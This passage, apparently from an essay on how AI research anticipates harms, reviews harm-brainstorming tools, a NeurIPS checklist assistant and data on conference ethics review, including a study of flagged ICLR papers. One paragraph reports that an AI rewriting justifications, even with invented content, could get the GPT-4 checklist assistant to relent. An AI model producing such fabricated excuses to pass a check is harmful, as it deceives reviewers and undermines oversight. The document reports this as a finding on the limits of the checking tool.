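| Stage | New harms listed (average) | Minutes spent (average) | New harms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 6.11 | 7.52 | 0.81 |
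| Searching online | 3.88 | 8.23 | 0.47 |
| Using BLIP | 7.00 | 10.52 | 0.67 |

The stages always came in this order, so participants had already used up their easiest ideas before they used BLIP, which makes its result more impressive in one way. Their ideas also became more varied with BLIP. One participant, who had published several papers on social media and mental health, thought mainly of mental health until BLIP prompted ideas about privacy, the economy and free speech.

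But someone can read a list of harms and write down seven of them without getting better at foreseeing harm. The experiment had no group that used another list, such as a printed page of headlines, so it can't show how much the software itself adds. In a second study, six doctoral students searched BLIP for harms relevant to their own projects, and all of them found several, in under 15 minutes on average. Neither study followed participants to see whether they wrote a better impact statement or changed their research.

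BLIP is also limited by its sources. Journalists mostly write about products already on sale, so a researcher with a truly new method may find nothing similar in BLIP.

Other tools use language models to suggest possible harms as well as retrieve reported ones. According to *RiskLens* (2026), AHA! produces examples of how a system's failures could affect particular groups of people, and ExploreGen lists possible uses of a technology and rates their risk under the EU's AI Act. RiskLens ranks past incidents by how closely they match a product's technical features, its users and how people operate it. *Farsight* (2024) presents a tool for people writing instructions for an AI application. The tool draws a tree that branches from the application to possible uses, then to the people involved, then to harms, and users can edit each branch.

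That order suits the three categories. A developer who has to name the uses first is more likely to notice a harmful use that she intends, and naming the people involved may lead her to think of bystanders. AHA!, as described, concentrates on failures, so it seems better suited to finding harm from incorrect outputs than job losses from a product that works correctly.

Language models tend to produce vague warnings unless instructed to be specific. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs the model in its brainstorming tool to write "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" rather than "Creates bias in the system". The same instruction would improve many statements by human authors. *ECHO* (2025) gives language models and paid online workers short scenarios in which a system behaves in a biased way, and asks what could follow.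 Because every scenario starts with biased behaviour, this method will not find harms from systems that are accurate and fair.

There is less evidence about forms and checklists, which conferences use. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, each team completed one of three well-known assessment forms for an imaginary video chatbot that was either general-purpose or built to interview job candidates. The study concluded that such forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. None of these experiments appears to have compared authors given the conference question's three categories with authors asked only to discuss negative impacts.

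A tool also has to reach people who see no need for it. Pang and colleagues cite interviews with 20 computer science researchers, none of whom was actively using any of the existing methods. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), where RAI stands for responsible AI, is about people who see no need for such tools and tries to persuade them with memorable stories.

Authors used Goldberg and colleagues' assistant while filling in the NeurIPS checklist, which required them to think about harm. The assistant compared each answer with the paper and suggested improvements. In a survey afterwards, 70% of respondents said they would change their paper or checklist. Authors submitted 40 papers to the assistant twice, and for three of these they changed their answer on impacts from "NA" to "yes".

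The assistant asked for improvements on at least eight of the fifteen questions in every submission. Of the 52 authors who described problems, 20 called it inaccurate and 14 too strict. The researchers also found that they could make it more lenient by having an AI rewrite the justifications, even with invented content. The assistant used GPT-4, which is now very old. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it would also write more convincing excuses, so a conference could not safely use such a tool to check authors who want to hide something.

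### What ethics reviewers ask for

Reviewers can point out harms that authors miss or leave out. At NAACL's 2021 conference, reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 papers in the main track (8%), and another 13 in two smaller tracks. After removing flags that had no explanation or no substance, the ethics chairs sent each of 113 papers to two of the 38 specialists on their committee.

According to NAACL, the specialists commented on all the flagged papers, but the chairs then made recommendations only on the 30 that still had a chance of acceptance. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 if the authors made changes, and rejecting four on ethical grounds. The chairs of each track made the final decisions and may have rejected some of the four for other reasons. Ethics review therefore led to the rejection of at most four of 1,967 submissions, or about 0.2%.

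Later in 2021, the ethics committee at ACL's main conference accepted 28 papers conditionally and rejected none. NeurIPS accepted several papers conditionally that year and rejected one on ethical grounds, according to Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*.

Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 67% of the reviews, reviewers recommended adding material to the paper, and in only 6% they recommended removing something. They asked authors to identify or discuss a problem in 51% of the reviews, and to take steps towards reducing one in 27%. Typical requests were to say more about possible misuse or to explain how a privacy attack could be prevented.

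Some requests affected the research. One reviewer asked a paper's authors to remove an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn, and the authors agreed to replace it. Another recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people in photographs were attractive. Whenever authors replied to an ethics review, they accepted at least part of the advice, but they were still waiting for a decision and had good reason to be agreeable. NeurIPS did not publish the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, and those exchanges may have been less friendly.

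Ethics review seems to improve what authors disclose, based on Benotti and Blackburn's figures. Among the ACL papers with ethics sections, 69% of those that had gone through ethics review discussed harms, compared with 43% of the others. The reviewed papers' ethics sections were also longer, averaging 46 lines compared with 26. The percentages work out to about 51 sections that discuss harms, but Benotti and Blackburn count 47, so the real gap may be a little different. Reviewers presumably flagged papers with more obvious harms, whose authors would have had more to write about anyway. But ACL required many of these authors to revise their papers before publication, so review probably made some difference to the text.

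### What happens to flagged papers after rejection

Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether ethics flags change the research itself. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another of the largest AI conferences, because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those for rejected papers. Researchers usually revise a rejected paper and submit it elsewhere, where the original reviewers have no influence.

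The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 that at least one reviewer had flagged. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The team then searched a large index of publications for later versions. Because authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors, the team read the 601 most promising matches by hand and confirmed 446.

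For each of these, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

| What changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable that related to the concern | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly the wording, such as claims or the discussion of harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

"Methods" here means data, models, tests and experimental design, and "procedures" means matters such as consent, oversight and access to the data. In the 76 papers that changed, authors took steps such as removing information that identified people, adding safety tests or obtaining approval from a review board.

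The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often replied at length to ethical criticism and made partial concessions, some of which were missing from the next version. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, while the others discussed technical matters. At least once, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a higher score than the others did, so its author could reasonably conclude that it was rejected for other reasons.

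The team invited 25 authors to an interview, and three agreed. One thought peer review was "mostly to filter out papers". Another agreed that several of the concerns were fair, but described review as an "editorial process" and cut the disputed part of the paper. This author also recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation, a change to the research that apparently wasn't prompted by the ethics flag. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and abstract but barely changed the methods.

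### How far the 17% can be trusted

The figure could overstate the effect of flags. Authors may change a project between two versions because they had already planned to, or because a technical reviewer asked. In six of the 25 review histories, the safeguard existed before the flag. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so it can't show how often authors add a safety test or remove names from a dataset without prompting.

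The share could also be too low. The team traced only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers, and a project abandoned because of an ethics flag leaves no second version to find. The share would be 4% if none of the 1,411 untraced projects changed, and 80% if authors dropped or fixed all of them because of the flag. Neither extreme is likely, since researchers abandon rejected papers for many reasons, but the estimate depends heavily on the untraced papers.

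The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted. Ethics review may well have had more effect on those papers, because their authors could revise them while the conference still had some influence.

Nishi and colleagues consider a change of wording inadequate because it leaves the research unchanged. That is too harsh on some of the 153 papers. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS mostly asked authors to add a discussion, and an author who adds one has done what the reviewer wanted. For a theorem that might help people break into private data, a clear warning may be all that anyone could ask for. The 217 papers with no observable change are more worrying, unless many of the flags were mistaken, which the study did not assess.

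Four researchers did the coding and met regularly to agree on how to apply the labels, but they did not report how often they agreed. Changes of wording can be hard to distinguish from changes of procedure. For example, a new sentence stating that participants gave consent might describe a new procedure or an old one the authors had forgotten to mention.

With those reservations, the main finding seems sound for the papers the team could trace. Even if flags caused all 76 changes, five out of six flagged projects reappeared with the same methods and procedures. The three interviews give some idea of how authors think, but they can't show what most of them think.

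### Proposals for making ethics review count

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then review the concern without telling the ordinary reviewers the earlier verdict. This would address the problem of concessions disappearing after a paper is rejected, while letting authors contest a flag they think was wrong.

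The plan depends on authors being honest. ICLR's reviews are public, so another conference could check them, but NeurIPS and ICML release rejected papers only if the authors agree. Those two conferences would have to share confidential records or trust authors, who have an obvious reason to keep quiet. Authors could also avoid the question by posting the paper online and not resubmitting it.

The workload looks manageable. Conferences would have some 800 papers to check if about three-quarters of the 1,100 flagged in 2026 failed, as in earlier years, and all those that failed came back. NAACL's specialists reviewed about six papers each, so this would take around 140 people, spread over several conferences.

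They also propose matching ethics reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, so that authors can't dismiss criticism as a misunderstanding. The idea is sensible, but it rests mainly on complaints from two of the three authors they interviewed, and authors whose papers are rejected often think the reviewers misunderstood them. Benotti and Blackburn's simpler suggestion is to let authors request an ethics review themselves, though this would help only conscientious authors.

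The most ambitious proposal would require authors to go through an early ethics review before submitting a full paper, so that reviewers could object to a dataset before anyone had collected it. But ICLR alone has received nearly 48,000 submissions in six years, and most of them were never flagged. Deng and colleagues also found, when they looked for volunteers, that researchers hesitate to show unfinished ideas to possible rivals. A conference could start with projects that collect data about people or plan to release a model with a high risk of misuse, where an early objection would prevent the most harm. Those criteria would miss many accurate systems with a harmful purpose, such as software that helps an oil company find new fields, so authors would also have to state what the finished system is for.
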